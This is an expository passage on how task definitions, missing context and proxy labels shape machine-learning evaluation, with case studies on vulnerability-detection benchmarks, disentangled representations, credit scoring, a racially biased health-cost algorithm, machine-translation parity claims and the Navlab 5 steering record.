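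A high score is also possible when the labels are correct. Let η(x) be the share of cases with text x in which the right label is "vulnerable". The best possible rule flags x whenever η(x) is above one half, and it is wrong in the remaining cases. Its average error is

E[min(η(x), 1 − η(x))],

which statisticians call the Bayes error. No model that receives only x can do better. Suppose ResizeOutputTensors appears in 100 programs and 30 of them let a zero through. The best answer is "secure" every time, and it is wrong 30 times. With more training data or a larger model, researchers could estimate the 30% more accurately, but they still could not tell which 30 programs are at risk. For that they would need c.

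The Bayes error can still be small, because it depends on how often each case occurs. If 99 of the 100 programs checked for zero, the label would still depend on context, but a guess of "secure" would nearly always be right. We therefore can't infer the size of the unavoidable error from the finding that 97% of labels depend on context.

In a benchmark, each function usually appears once, with one label, so the dataset contains no visible contradictions. A model can then score well by using shortcuts. For example, if a dataset has equal numbers of functions from two projects, and 90% of the functions from one are labelled vulnerable but only 10% from the other, a model could be right 90% of the time by recognising each project's naming style and predicting its more common label. That shortcut would be useless on a third project.

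Some of the words a model relies on may be real evidence, since a human reviewer would also be suspicious of a function that copies memory without checking its size. Word counts mix this kind of clue with naming style. Risse and colleagues also acknowledge that they did not prove that the leading models rely on shortcuts.

### The paired test and its null baseline

A more direct way to check whether a model responds to the flaw is to test it on the same function before and after the patch. The two versions share most of their words and their naming style. In *Uncovering the Limits of Machine Learning for Automatic Vulnerability Detection*, Risse and Böhme found that models with up to 70% accuracy on the usual test could not distinguish the two versions. PrimeVul, a later benchmark, made this a standard paired test. The model classifies each version separately, and a pair counts as correct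 only if the model labels the vulnerable version vulnerable and the patched version safe.

Cichoń and Dmitruk (2026), in *A Function-Level Vulnerability Score Measures Flag Rate More Than the Model*, gave the paired test to 68 language models. To interpret the results, they calculated the scores of a null baseline that ignores the code and flags every function with the same probability p. This baseline flags the vulnerable version and clears the patched one with probability p(1 − p), and it gets the pair backwards with the same probability. It flags both with probability p² and clears both with probability (1 − p)².

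The baseline's F1 follows from counting. In n pairs, it makes on average np correct flags, np false alarms and n(1 − p) misses. F1 equals twice the correct flags, divided by twice the correct flags plus the false alarms and the misses:

F1 = 2np / (2np + np + n(1 − p)) = 2p / (1 + 2p).

If p is 1, the baseline flags everything and its F1 is 2/3 (about 0.67), although it gets no pair right. The table compares two such baselines with four of the models on 1,000 pairs.

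| System | F1 | Pairs correct | Both flagged | Both cleared | Pairs reversed | Correct minus reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flag everything (p = 1) | 0.667 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Toss a coin (p = 0.5) | 0.500 | 0.250 | 0.250 | 0.250 | 0.250 | 0 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.672 | 0.111 | 0.819 | 0.051 | 0.019 | 0.092 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.628 | 0.177 | 0.533 | 0.271 | 0.019 | 0.158 |
| Grok 4.3 | 0.667 | 0.254 | 0.530 | 0.179 | 0.037 | 0.217 |
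| Qwen3-8B | 0.590 | 0.207 | 0.443 | 0.237 | 0.112 | 0.095 |

GPT-5.2, an older OpenAI model, had the highest F1 of the seven models that Cichoń and Dmitruk accessed through commercial services. But its F1 was barely higher than flagging everything would give, and it got only 11.1% of pairs right. Cichoń and Dmitruk also ran the seven models on five other sets of pairs. Over all 42 combinations of model and benchmark, F1 rose with the share of pairs in which the model flagged both versions (rank correlation of 0.86), but had almost no relation to the share of pairs it got right (0.16).

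The share of correct pairs can also mislead. Flipping a coin gets 25% of pairs right, a higher share than 65 of the 68 models got. It also reverses 25% of pairs, so Cichoń and Dmitruk subtract the share of reversed pairs from the share of correct ones. The difference is zero for any baseline that ignores the code, whatever its p. For 37 of the 68 models, the difference was too close to zero to distinguish from chance.

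GPT-5.2 did better than chance on this measure. It gave different answers to the two versions in 130 of the 1,000 pairs, and in 111 of those (85%) both answers were correct. Qwen3-8B, a much smaller model, gave different answers in 319 pairs and got both right in 207 (65%). So GPT-5.2 seldom distinguished the two versions, but was usually right when it did. Readers could not tell this from its F1 alone or from its share of correct pairs alone.

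A low score on the paired test doesn't necessarily mean that a model reasons badly. The model is given one function without its context and has to call the patched version safe, but Risse and colleagues could imagine a dangerous context for most functions labelled secure. Li, Xu and colleagues (2025) give an example in *Everything You Wanted to Know About LLM-based Vulnerability Detection*. A function stored a message's length in a variable that was too small for messages over 64 kilobytes, and the patch enlarged the variable. GPT-4o still flagged the patched version, on the grounds that a function called erealloc might fail to obtain memory and return a null pointer, which the next step would then use. The standard function realloc behaves that way, but this program's erealloc shuts the program down if it fails, so the danger never arises. The benchmark counts GPT-4o's answer as wrong, but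 a human expert given the same text might have answered the same way.

### What the text still reveals

Cichoń and Dmitruk also found that the text of a function carries more information about the label than the models' answers reflect. They trained linear probes, simple classifiers that take a language model's internal activations as input. For each pair, the probe had to score the vulnerable version higher than the patched one, so guessing would succeed half the time. With the six models they examined most closely, the probes ranked 81% to 82% of pairs correctly, compared with 50% to 57% for the models' own answers scored the same way.

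Much of this success could come from length. Patches usually add code, and the patched version was longer in 87.5% of pairs, so a rule that always picks the shorter function as vulnerable beats every probe. Cichoń and Dmitruk therefore looked separately at 564 pairs whose lengths differed by less than 5%. On those pairs, the median success rate over 67 models was 78%, compared with 64% for a classifier based on weighted word counts. On 125 pairs where the patch removed code, the median fell to 55%, which is close to chance.

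The probes seem to detect the kind of code that patches add, not just its length. A missing check is a reasonable warning sign, so this is some evidence that the text narrows down the answer. It is compatible with Risse and colleagues' finding, because a clue can make one label more likely without determining it. Ranking two versions is also easier than judging one function alone. The probes learned from labelled pairs, whereas the language models received no training on the task. Cichoń and Dmitruk did not measure how well people do on these pairs. They suggest that a better benchmark would include only pairs that a reader can decide from the text.

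### Supplying the rest of the program

One fix is to give the model c as well as x. Missing context can make a model judge unsafe code safe, as well as the reverse. In an example from *VULPO* (2025), a Linux driver calls a function and uses the result without checking that it exists. The function can return nothing when memory runs out, but the driver's own code does not show this. Qwen3-4B, a small language model, consistently judged the code safe until the researchers also gave it the code of the called function and of another function that function relies on.

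Adding more code to the input does not help by itself, at least for smaller models. In *Beyond Function-Level Analysis*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested two older models on three datasets, appending to each function its callers, the functions it calls and the global variables it uses. Accuracy fell in all six comparisons, by 0.5 to 3.2 percentage points. They then had a language model select the most relevant pieces of context and trained a detector to reason about them in writing. This detector reached 67.8% on PrimeVul, compared with 55.2% for the best earlier method. Selecting the context raised accuracy only when combined with the training in reasoning.

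Selection matters because most of the surrounding code is irrelevant. Sun, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *ChainVul*, describe a function that had 67 direct callers and callees, but its flaw involved only that function and one other. They built a benchmark of 1,000 vulnerabilities and traced each one from its origin to the point where it does harm. In nearly 60% of cases, the patched code alone was not enough to understand the flaw. This is lower than Risse and colleagues' 100%, but a patch may cover several functions, and the two studies applied different criteria. When Sun and colleagues gave models the context they had traced, the models' paired accuracy improved by up to 16%.

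The context that Sun and colleagues supplied may not be a legitimate input, because they chose it by analysing known vulnerabilities. An auditor looking for unknown flaws would not know which two of the 68 functions matter. The experiment therefore measures how well a model reasons when given the right evidence, but not how well it finds that evidence. Risse and colleagues raise a similar objection to giving a model only the statements that affect one suspicious line, since somebody must first choose the line.

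Other flaws depend on what the program is for. A function that returns a customer's address may be correct in a delivery company's internal tool and a serious leak on a public website. *Antaeus* (2026) presents a system in which a language model first reads all of a project's files and describes the program's purpose, its users and the objects that need protection, such as passwords and configuration files. The system then supplies this description whenever it examines a single function.

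Even a complete repository may not determine the answer. One recent vulnerability allowed users to share files that they had no permission to download. Whether this is a flaw depends on the application's rules about sharing, which a reader may not be able to infer from the code alone. A few of the flaws in Risse and colleagues' sample depended on the user's machine, for instance on whether a certain file existed there. The task statement may therefore need to list a security policy and a description of the environment as inputs, along with the code.

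Supplying the context does not remove shortcuts from a dataset either. A model that scored well by recognising a project's naming style could do the same given the whole repository, so researchers would still need the paired test or something like it.

The poor results on single functions are also weak evidence of what language models can do with access to the whole codebase. In 2026, models with that access found real flaws.

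### Asking for a condition

The other repair keeps the input and changes the output. The text of ResizeOutputTensors does not determine whether the program is vulnerable, but it does determine that the function crashes when num_splits is 0, which is true in both program A and program B. In symbols, x does not determine y, but it largely determines the set of contexts c for which g(x, c) is "vulnerable". A model can describe that set, and someone who knows the program can check whether its context belongs to it.

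Risse and colleagues suggested this approach and a simpler one, in which the model may decline to answer. But none of their 151 vulnerabilities could be identified from the function alone, so a model that declined whenever the text was insufficient would almost never answer.

Liu and Böhme (2026), in *LLM-based Code Auditing by Inferring and Evaluating Developer Assumptions*, built a system called Creed that gives conditional answers. It sends a language model a single prompt with these steps:

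1. List the actions that the function performs.
2. Infer what the developer assumed when writing each one.
3. Judge whether each assumption is reasonable by the standards of good security practice.
4. Work out the conditions under which it would fail.
5. Report the potential vulnerabilities that follow.

One test case is a function that signs users in. It returns the same error message for an unknown email address and a wrong password, so that an attacker cannot find out who has an account. Creed inferred this purpose and judged it reasonable. It then found that the function runs an extra calculation on the password only when the account exists. If that calculation causes a noticeable delay, an attacker can use the delay to tell whether an account exists.

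Liu and Böhme tested Creed on 50 functions with vulnerabilities disclosed between September 2025 and March 2026. A report counted as correct if one of its findings explained the known flaw and the conditions behind it. A second language model judged the reports, and the researchers checked every match it accepted. Creed explained 39 of the 50 flaws. In a paired test, which also required it not to report the flaw in the patched function, it got 33 of 50 pairs right. The language model Creed uses, when given a more general prompt and extra reasoning time, explained 34 flaws and got 26 pairs right.

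These figures are not comparable with the 11.1% of pairs that GPT-5.2 got right, because Creed only had to stop reporting one particular flaw in the patched function. It could still report other flaws without losing credit, and it did not have to classify the function as safe. The new success check therefore omits the part of the old question that could not be answered from the text.

The drawback is that somebody has to read the reports. Creed produced 310 findings for the 50 functions, or about eight for every known flaw it explained. Liu and Böhme inspected the first finding for each function by hand. Of these 50, 23 described the known flaw and another 14 described real vulnerabilities that the test did not target, 11 of which developers had already patched. The remaining 13 were false alarms. In ten of those, Creed's condition was correct, but code elsewhere in the program prevented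 it from arising. After a conditional answer, a person or another program must still check whether the surrounding code allows the condition to occur.

### A proof for disentangled representations

In vulnerability detection, each input lacks information that is elsewhere in the program, so giving the model more of the program can supply what is missing. The problem is more severe for disentangled representations, where, according to one result, even unlimited inputs would not determine the answer.

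Researchers often assume that a few independent factors produce their data. In pictures of a square, the factors might be the square's position and its brightness. A representation is a list of numbers that a model computes from each picture. The representation is disentangled if each number tracks one factor, so that moving the square changes one number and brightening it changes another. In the unsupervised version of the task, the model has to learn such a representation from the pictures alone, without being told what the factors are.

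Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018) proved in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* that separating the true factors of variation using unlabelled data alone is impossible in general without further assumptions. Let z = (z₁, …, z_d) be the true factors, with d ≥ 2 and all factors independent. Their theorem states that there are infinitely many invertible functions f for which f(z) has exactly the same distribution as z, but almost everywhere a change in any one factor changes every coordinate of f(z).

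A rotation gives a simple case. Let z₁ be the square's position and z₂ its brightness, and suppose that both follow the standard bell curve, independently of each other. Now define

u₁ = (z₁ + z₂)/√2 and u₂ = (z₁ − z₂)/√2.

These two numbers also follow the standard bell curve and are independent. Moving or brightening the square changes both of them.

We can now generate the pictures in two ways. We can sample z₁ and z₂ and draw the square, or sample u₁ and u₂, convert them back into a position and a brightness, and draw the same square. Both processes produce the same pictures with the same frequencies, so a learning method given only the pictures cannot determine which process produced them. Yet a representation that is disentangled under one process is entangled under the other. The rotation works because of the shape of the bell curve, but the theorem also covers other distributions,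 such as uniform ones.

This is a failure of Hadamard's uniqueness condition, and *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) points out that the result holds even with infinite data. People may find position and brightness more natural than the two mixtures, but they do not get that preference from the pictures.

The theorem concerns arbitrary data, and real data may have structure that helps, so Locatello and colleagues also ran an experiment. They trained more than 12,000 models with six methods on seven datasets for which they knew the true factors. The choice of method explained only 37% of the variation in disentanglement scores. Adding the strength of each method's main setting raised this to 59%, and the rest came from the random numbers used to start training. Some models scored well, but the researchers found no reliable way to identify them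 without the true factors. When they took settings that had worked on one dataset and tried them on another, with a different measure of disentanglement, those settings did at least as well as a random choice in only 54.9% of trials.

To make the answer unique, researchers have to add information or assumptions to the task. They can label some of the factors, say which pictures have a factor in common, or use the order of frames in a video. They can also assume that the true factors have a particular form, although the theorem implies that such an assumption has to fit both the model and the data. Locatello and colleagues ask researchers to state which of these they rely on.

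## Defining the answer and the cases it covers

Whether a function lets an attacker in is a matter of fact, even when you can't tell from its code. Many other tasks have no such fact to discover. A bank that wants to predict which borrowers will default must first decide how late a payment has to be to count as a default, which it can't learn from its records. It must also decide which borrowers the predictions are for, since next year's applicants may differ from last year's.

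David Hand (2006), in *Classifier Technology and the Illusion of Progress*, argued that uncertainty of this kind can swamp the differences between learning methods. Hand, a statistician who worked on credit scoring, first showed how small those differences often are. On ten standard datasets chosen at random, he compared the error rates from always guessing the most common class, from linear discriminant analysis (a 1936 method that classifies cases by a weighted sum of their inputs), and from the best method he could find in the literature. On the Segmentation dataset, the error rates were 76.0%, 8.3% and 1.4%. The linear method achieved (76.0 − 8.3) / (76.0 − 1.4), or 91%, of the best method's improvement over guessing. Across the ten datasets, this figure ranged from 85% to 100%.

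A more sophisticated method can gain only a few more percentage points. Hand claims that mistakes about the problem itself, such as a wrong class definition or an outdated population, can easily outweigh that gain.

### Where a default begins

Lenders commonly define default as falling three months behind with repayments. Hand contrasts this with a tumour, which a patient either has or does not have. Nothing special happens at three months, and a lender might find four months more useful if economic conditions changed. A borrower who fell three months behind and then caught up would then count as a good customer, though the three-month definition makes them a defaulter.

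Some definitions combine several thresholds. In one that Hand cites for credit cards, an account is good if it has been open for at least ten months, was active in six of the last ten, had purchases of more than $50 in at least three of the last 24, and was 30 days late no more than once in those 24. An account is bad if it was 90 days late with at least $50 owing, was 60 days late three times in a year with such a balance, or ended in bankruptcy. An account that was 30 days late twice is neither good nor bad. A lender that trains and tests only on accounts labeled good or bad leaves out the borderline customers, who are probably the hardest to classify.

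A lender that changes its threshold can relabel its old customers and train again, but only if it kept the original payment records. Hand notes that many lenders do not keep them. Jerome Friedman (2006), in a *Comment* on Hand's article, replied that storage is cheap and that everyone should keep the raw data. He also suggested predicting the underlying number, here the months in arrears, instead of a yes-or-no label. The lender can then change the threshold it applies to the prediction without training a new model.

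### What wrong labels do to the odds

Labels can also be wrong under any definition, for example because a clerk entered a payment against the wrong account. Hand worked out what happens when nobody suspects such errors. Let p be the true probability that an applicant with given characteristics repays, and let r = p/(1 − p) be the odds. Suppose that a fraction δ of the labels in each class are swapped. A model that fits these labels perfectly will estimate the probability of repayment as

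p* = (1 − δ)p + δ(1 − p).

Dividing p* by 1 − p* gives the apparent odds:

r* = (r + ε) / (εr + 1), where ε = δ/(1 − δ).

Suppose that accepting a bad customer costs the bank three times as much as refusing a good one. The bank should lend whenever the odds of repayment are above 3. An applicant with a true probability of 0.8 has odds of 4, so the bank should lend. But if 10% of the labels are swapped, the model estimates 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.74. The apparent odds are 0.74/0.26, or about 2.85, so the bank refuses.

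The model still ranks the applicants correctly, so a bank that knew about the errors could correct for them by moving its threshold. Putting r = 3 into the formula gives a new threshold of 2.33, and the applicant passes. If the bank is unaware of the errors, it will wrongly refuse everyone whose true odds are between 3 and 4.33.

If the two kinds of mistake cost the same, the threshold is 1 and the label errors don't change any decisions, because odds of 1 stay at 1. The damage grows as the costs become more unequal. With 10% of labels swapped, even an applicant who is certain to repay has apparent odds of only 0.9/0.1 = 9, so a bank that required odds of 10 would lend to nobody.

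### Labels that arrive two years late

Hand's main evidence about changing populations comes from 92,258 customers who took out 24-month personal loans from a large British bank between January 1993 and November 1997. The bank had 17 facts about each customer, and 8.86% of the customers turned out bad. A rule that Hand built at the start of the period and left unchanged made more and more mistakes as time went on, so the customers must have changed.

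He then compared linear discriminant analysis with a decision tree, a more flexible method that sorts customers by a series of questions. He trained both on every second customer among the first 5,000 and tested them on the alternate customers up to the 60,000th. The tree did better at first, but its advantage began to shrink from around the 40,000th customer.

The bank could not have used the tree for most of that time. A 24-month loan counts as good only once the 24 months are over, so the full set of labels for the first 5,000 customers became available two years after the last of them had borrowed. (Defaults show up sooner, but training on those alone would give a distorted sample.) By then the bank was considering roughly its 40,000th customer, at about the point where the tree's advantage was fading.

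The study covers one bank and two methods, and it does not show the tree doing worse than the linear rule. It is a reason not to give up much for a small gain in accuracy, but it does not suggest that a flexible method would do harm.

Robert Stine (2006), in another *Comment*, described a similar experience with hiring. He helped a company build a model to identify the applicants most likely to succeed, but the model was a disappointment. They had to wait two years to learn which employees had succeeded, and in the meantime both the economy and the people applying changed. The company had also rearranged its application form to emphasise the questions the model relied on, which probably changed what the answers measured.

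Using a model can also remove cases from later data. Stine credits Hand with the example of a bank that finds that drivers of white cars are poor risks and stops lending to them. When the bank builds a new model some years later, none of its customers drives a white car, so the data contain no sign that white cars matter. The bank wants predictions for all applicants, but it has labels only for those it accepted.

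### The replies and Hand's rejoinder

Friedman agreed with most of Hand's premises but not with the conclusion that progress was largely an illusion. On the Segmentation dataset, linear discriminant analysis achieves 91% of the possible improvement but makes nearly six times as many mistakes as the best method. On six of the ten datasets, it makes at least 45% more mistakes. Friedman argued that the ratio of mistakes is usually what matters. If a system that reads postcodes makes twice as many errors, for example, the post office pays twice as much to handle the misdirected mail.

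He also denied that older methods are safer when the population changes. Nearly all modern methods let developers adjust how strongly regularisation favours simple functions. Developers who expect change can regularise more than the level that scores best on the usual tests, since those tests use data from the old population. Linear discriminant analysis allows less control, and a few extreme cases with wrong labels can badly distort it.

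Robert Holte (2006), in *Elaboration on Two Points Raised*, supported Hand's case for simple rules with results from 15 datasets. He measured how much accuracy rose when a decision tree went from no questions to one level of questions, and from one level to two. Returns diminished in most cases, with the first step bringing the larger gain, but on four datasets the second step gained clearly more than the first.

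Holte also argued that classifiers can be compared fairly despite some kinds of uncertainty. He and a colleague had developed cost curves, which plot a classifier's expected cost against a number from 0 to 1 that combines how common each class is with how costly each kind of mistake is. On a set of Japanese credit applications, a full decision tree had the lower expected cost when this number was below about 0.45, and a single-level tree did when it was above. A lender unsure of its exact costs could still choose between the trees if it knew whether its number was above or below 0.45. The method does not help when the people within a class change, for instance when a new sort of customer begins to default.

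In his *Rejoinder* (2006), Hand called his own account a half-empty glass and Friedman's a half-full one. He accepted the postcode example because handwriting presumably changes slowly. In fields that change fast, he would put little trust even in a tenfold reduction in the error rate from 0.001 to 0.0001. He also softened his thesis, saying that there had been real advances but that people had exaggerated their practical effect.

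Hand admitted that he could not easily prove his case by example. If he showed a simple model beating a complex one after the population changed, a critic could build a still more complex model that allowed for the change. He concluded that simple models are preferable when the modeller does not know what is unusual about the problem. This condition makes his thesis hard to refute, because people can always say after a failure that the modeller should have known.

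### How far the thesis holds for modern systems

Whether simple methods capture most of the available accuracy depends on the kind of input. In the rejoinder, Hand suggested that complicated boundaries between classes are rare because people choose input variables that they expect to separate the classes. A loan application, for example, asks about income because it bears on repayment. But nobody chooses individual pixels or points in a sound wave for this reason. In image recognition, speech recognition and translation, large neural networks have improved on simple methods by far more than a few percentage points.

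Hand's warning still applies to data in tables and sometimes to text. Simple methods did nearly as well as complex ones in the corrected civil war studies, and simple methods using word counts did so on BigVul.

The claim about uncertainty in the problem applies much more widely. A larger model would not have protected the weather model AIFS from a change in its soil-moisture input, or corrected the wrong labels in BigVul. But uncertainty about the problem can only obscure differences of about its own size, so it makes a gain of one or two points doubtful, but not the difference between a working system and a broken one.

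### When health cost stands in for health need

A bank that sets its threshold at three months at least measures late payment, the quantity it cares about. In other tasks, nobody has recorded the quantity of interest, so developers train on a proxy label, a recorded quantity used in its place.

Hospitals and insurers in the United States run care-management programmes, which give patients with complex needs extra appointments and attention from nurses. Places are expensive, so health systems use software to choose the patients. By industry estimates, such tools score about 200 million people a year. They are meant to find the patients who would benefit most. Since nobody can observe how a patient would have done without the programme, health systems assume that those with the greatest need would benefit most. Need is also hard to measure, so developers commonly predict the cost of care, which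 insurers record for every patient.

*Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined one widely used tool at a large academic hospital. Its main sample contained 6,079 patients who identified as Black and 43,539 who identified as White, from 2013 to 2015. The tool used a year of insurance claims, but not the patient's race, to predict total medical spending in the following year. The hospital automatically identified patients in the top 3% of scores for the programme and asked doctors to consider anyone above the 55th percentile. The researchers had the tool's inputs, its scores, the label it predicted and the patients' later medical records, which is unusual for outsiders.

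At the threshold for automatic identification, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions and White patients 3.8, a difference of 26.3%. Black patients also had more severe high blood pressure, diabetes, anaemia and kidney failure than White patients with the same score.

The score predicted cost about equally well for both groups. At the median score, Black patients went on to cost $5,147 and White patients $4,995. But among patients with the same number of chronic conditions, Black patients cost an average of $1,801 less per year. Obermeyer and colleagues list possible reasons, including transport barriers, the demands of work and childcare, distrust of doctors, and discrimination. A sick person who gets little care costs little, so an accurate prediction of their cost underestimates their need.

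Checking the dataset against itself could not have exposed this, because the recorded costs may all have been correct. The hospital also could not have corrected it by moving its threshold, as Hand's bank could. Hand's formula assumes that errors are equally frequent in both classes and unrelated to who the applicant is. Here, the gap between cost and need was larger for one group, so patients with equal needs could fall on different sides of the threshold wherever it was set.

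To estimate the effect on admissions, the researchers simulated replacing healthier White patients just above the threshold with sicker Black patients just below it, until Black and White patients at the threshold were equally healthy. In the simulation, the share of Black patients in the automatically identified group rose from 17.7% to 46.5%.

They also trained three new models on the same kind of data, changing only the label. The table describes the 3% of patients whom each model scored highest.

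| Label | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic conditions | Black patients in the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Number of active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

The three models look alike by the usual measures of prediction, since none of these shares of cost or illness differs by more than 4.4 percentage points. But the proportion of Black patients nearly doubles from one model to another. Someone comparing only the models' accuracy would have had little reason to notice the choice of label.

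The 26.7% is a better guide to what a new label can achieve, because the 46.5% comes from the simulation, which used the illnesses that patients turned out to have. A working model has to predict them.

The manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3,695,943 patients across the country and confirmed the result. At equal scores, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions in total than White patients. The manufacturer and the researchers then tried a label that combined predicted health with predicted cost. Without any other change to the method, the excess fell to 7,758, a reduction of 84%.

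Leaving the final decision to doctors had raised the share of Black patients only slightly. Of the patients enrolled, 19.2% were Black. Choosing at random among patients with similar scores would have given 18.3%, and choosing those with the worst predicted health at each score would have given 26.9%.

The number of chronic conditions is also a proxy for need. Someone who rarely sees a doctor may have undiagnosed diabetes, so the count may understate the needs of people with poor access to care. Even a perfect measure of need would not show who benefits from the programme.

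In a later article, *The Long Road to Fairer Algorithms*, Kusner and Loftus (2020) recommend drawing a causal diagram to make such assumptions explicit. For this task, the diagram would show how access to care affects cost and how race affects access, even if the dataset has no column for access. They caution that several diagrams may fit the same data, so the modeller also needs experiments or expert knowledge to identify the right one. The label in sepsis prediction poses a similar problem, because clinicians would have started treatment hours before the onset time given by the standard definition.

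### A sentence or a whole article

A task statement must also specify the unit that people judge. For translation, the unit can be a sentence or a whole document, and in 2018 this choice affected whether a machine appeared to translate as well as a person.

In March 2018, Microsoft researchers reported that their system had reached human parity in translating news from Chinese into English. *Achieving Human Parity on Automatic Chinese to English News Translation* (Hassan, Aue and colleagues, 2018) defined parity as the absence of a statistically significant difference between people's scores for the machine's translations and for human ones. The researchers collected at least 1,827 ratings per system in their main comparison, which matters because a small enough study would find parity in almost any comparison under this definition.

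Bilingual crowd workers saw a Chinese sentence and one translation of it, and rated from 0 to 100 how accurately the translation conveyed the meaning. The best Microsoft system averaged 69.0 and a professional translation 68.5. Another human translation, the official reference for the test set, averaged only 62.1, so "human" quality spanned more than six points. Hassan and colleagues stated that parity did not mean the translations were free of errors, and that it might not extend to other languages or subjects.

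The score for a system was an average over sentences, each scored on its own, so it could not penalise inconsistency between them. One article in the test set concerned a new app, which the human translator called "WeChat Move the Car" throughout. The machine translation used "Twitter Move Car", "WeChat mobile" and "WeChat Move". A rater who saw only the sentence with "WeChat mobile" would have had little reason to object, but a reader of the whole article might think there were three apps.

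Some sentences do not contain enough information to be translated correctly. A Chinese sentence about Zhang Binbin and her family may not show whether Zhang is a man or a woman, but natural English requires "his" or "her". The Microsoft system wrote "his", although Zhang is a woman. A human translator could find this out from the rest of the article, but the system translated one sentence at a time.

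Läubli, Sennrich and Volk (2018), in *Has Machine Translation Achieved Human Parity?*, tested how the unit of evaluation affects judgments of the same translations. They hired professional translators to compare the human version with the machine's, either in isolated sentences or in whole articles. Some saw the Chinese text and judged which version expressed its meaning better. Others saw only the English and judged which was better English.

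| Question | Unit | Preferred machine | Tie | Preferred human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meaning | Sentence | 49.5% | 9.1% | 41.4% |
| Meaning | Article | 37.0% | 11.0% | 52.0% |
| English | Sentence | 31.7% | 17.3% | 51.0% |
| English | Article | 22.0% | 28.5% | 49.5% |

When raters judged meaning one sentence at a time, they showed no statistically significant preference between the human and machine translations, which agrees with the Microsoft result. When they judged whole articles, they significantly preferred the human translations, choosing them in 104 of the 178 comparisons that weren't ties.

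The unit does not explain the whole difference between the studies. Raters who judged the English preferred the human version even for single sentences, and the Microsoft study had asked only about meaning. The new experiment was also small, with four raters for each question, and the 200 judgements in each article row are not fully independent because more than one rater judged the same texts.

### Which texts, and whose judgement

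*Attaining the Unattainable?* (Toral, Castilho and colleagues, 2018) found that about half of the 2,001 Chinese sentences in the test set were translations of English news. The set came from a yearly competition run by the Conference on Machine Translation (WMT). Translated text tends to be simpler than original writing, and the sentences from Chinese newspapers had a vocabulary 13% more varied, by one measure, than the translated ones. A system that does well on the translated half is partly recovering text that was first written in English.

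Toral and colleagues separated the two halves and re-analysed the ratings that Microsoft had published. On text originally in Chinese, the human translation was significantly better. On text originally in English, the machine scored slightly higher, but not significantly so. The system, the crowd workers and their scores were unchanged, and the unit was still the sentence. The parity disappeared when the cases were restricted to text originally in Chinese, which is what a reader of Chinese news would want translated.

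They also ran a new comparison in which two professional translators and three language-technology researchers ranked translations while able to see the neighbouring sentences. On text originally in Chinese, the professionals put the human version well ahead, by 2.247 to 1.197 on a scale computed from the rankings. The researchers' scores were closer, at 1.324 and 0.940, and the difference was not significant. The professionals also agreed with each other more, with a kappa of 0.254 compared with 0.130 for the researchers. Kappa measures agreement beyond what chance would produce and has a maximum of 1.

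Five people are too few to show that training caused the difference. All three researchers were native Chinese speakers, while one of the two professionals was a native English speaker and may have been quicker to notice awkward English. A kappa of 0.254 is still low, so even the professionals often disagreed about which translation was better.

*A Set of Recommendations for Assessing Human–Machine Parity in Language Translation* (Läubli, Castilho and colleagues, 2020) combined the two teams' work. One team, without knowing which version was which, checked translations of 150 sentences. It found at least one error in 118 sentences of the machine's version, 81 of the original human version and 103 of a second human version, which an agency had edited heavily to make the English fluent. The second human version left out words in 69 sentences, and the machine's in 56. When professional translators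 compared these two versions for meaning, they had no significant preference, even with whole articles. Under Hassan and colleagues' definition, the machine had therefore reached parity in meaning with one professional translation but not with another.

The paper recommends professional raters, whole documents, a separate question about fluency, original source texts, and human translations not heavily edited for fluency. WMT adopted two of these recommendations in 2019, using only original texts and letting raters see the surrounding document. Its raters had scored an English-to-Czech system above the human translation in 2018, but in 2019 they scored the same system significantly below it. The gap was 11% to 22% when they judged isolated segments (usually single sentences), 24% for segments in context, and 39% for whole documents.

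### Translation evaluation in 2025 and 2026

Language models can now read a whole article before translating it, so they need not lose track of an app's name from one sentence to the next. Researchers have also changed the test material, and with it the cases covered. The organisers' report on WMT's 2025 competition is subtitled "Time to Stop Evaluating on Easy Test Sets".

In *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems*, Kocmi, Avramidis and colleagues (2025) ranked systems by automatic scores but said that an official ranking based on human evaluation would replace theirs. They warned that automatic scores may favour systems that produce several translations and use a similar score to choose among them.

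Besides giving a translation an overall score, human raters now mark the faulty passages in it and grade each as minor or major. According to *In the Blind* (2026), the 2026 evaluation covered 48 systems and collected 561,481 of these marks, 49.1% of them major. *In the Blind* entered its own reference translations as a competing system, so raters judged them like the other systems' translations. *Contrastive ESA* (2026) is about a version of the method in which raters evaluate several translations at once, as the professionals did in the 2018 retests.

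Researchers have not settled how much context matters. One paper from the 2025 conference is titled *Context is ubiquitous, but rarely changes judgments*, and another, from 2026, is titled *The Blindness of Document-Level Translation Evaluation*. Even if context rarely changes a judgement, it can still determine which of two systems scores better. Suppose two systems each translate 100 sentences, and raters who see the sentences separately find ten faults in each system's work. If the full document reveals four more faults in one system's translations, context has changed only four of 200 judgements, but that system now has 40% more faults than the other. We cannot tell from the 2026 marks how often this happens, because the published data leave the type of every error blank.

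## Human involvement as a constraint: self-driving from 1995 to today

Readers can't tell from a machine translation how much an editor corrected it. If such human help matters, the task statement has to limit it as one of the operating constraints. Self-driving is a clear example, because people have used the term for vehicles that left very different amounts of work to humans.

### Navlab 5's steering record

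In July 1995, Dean Pomerleau and Todd Jochem of Carnegie Mellon University travelled from Pittsburgh to San Diego in Navlab 5, a converted Pontiac minivan. A program called RALPH located the road in images from a video camera, and a motor turned the steering wheel. Jochem (2015) reports in *Back to the Future* that the van drove autonomously for 2,797 of the 2,849 miles, or 98.2%.

The van steered on those miles while the researchers handled the throttle and brake, as Carnegie Mellon Robotics Institute's *Navlab 5* states. They also took the wheel when RALPH could not steer. Carnegie Mellon University's *Look, Ma, No Hands* (2015) lists the causes as newly paved roads without lane markings, low sun and shadows.

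Whether 98.2% is a good result depends on the task. *Rapidly Adapting Machine Vision for Automated Vehicle Steering* (Pomerleau and Jochem, 1996) described RALPH as a system that "helps automobile drivers steer", and 98.2% is impressive for that task. If the task is to drive without a human, the van completed none of the 2,849 miles, because a person controlled its speed throughout.

### A desert race with nobody on board

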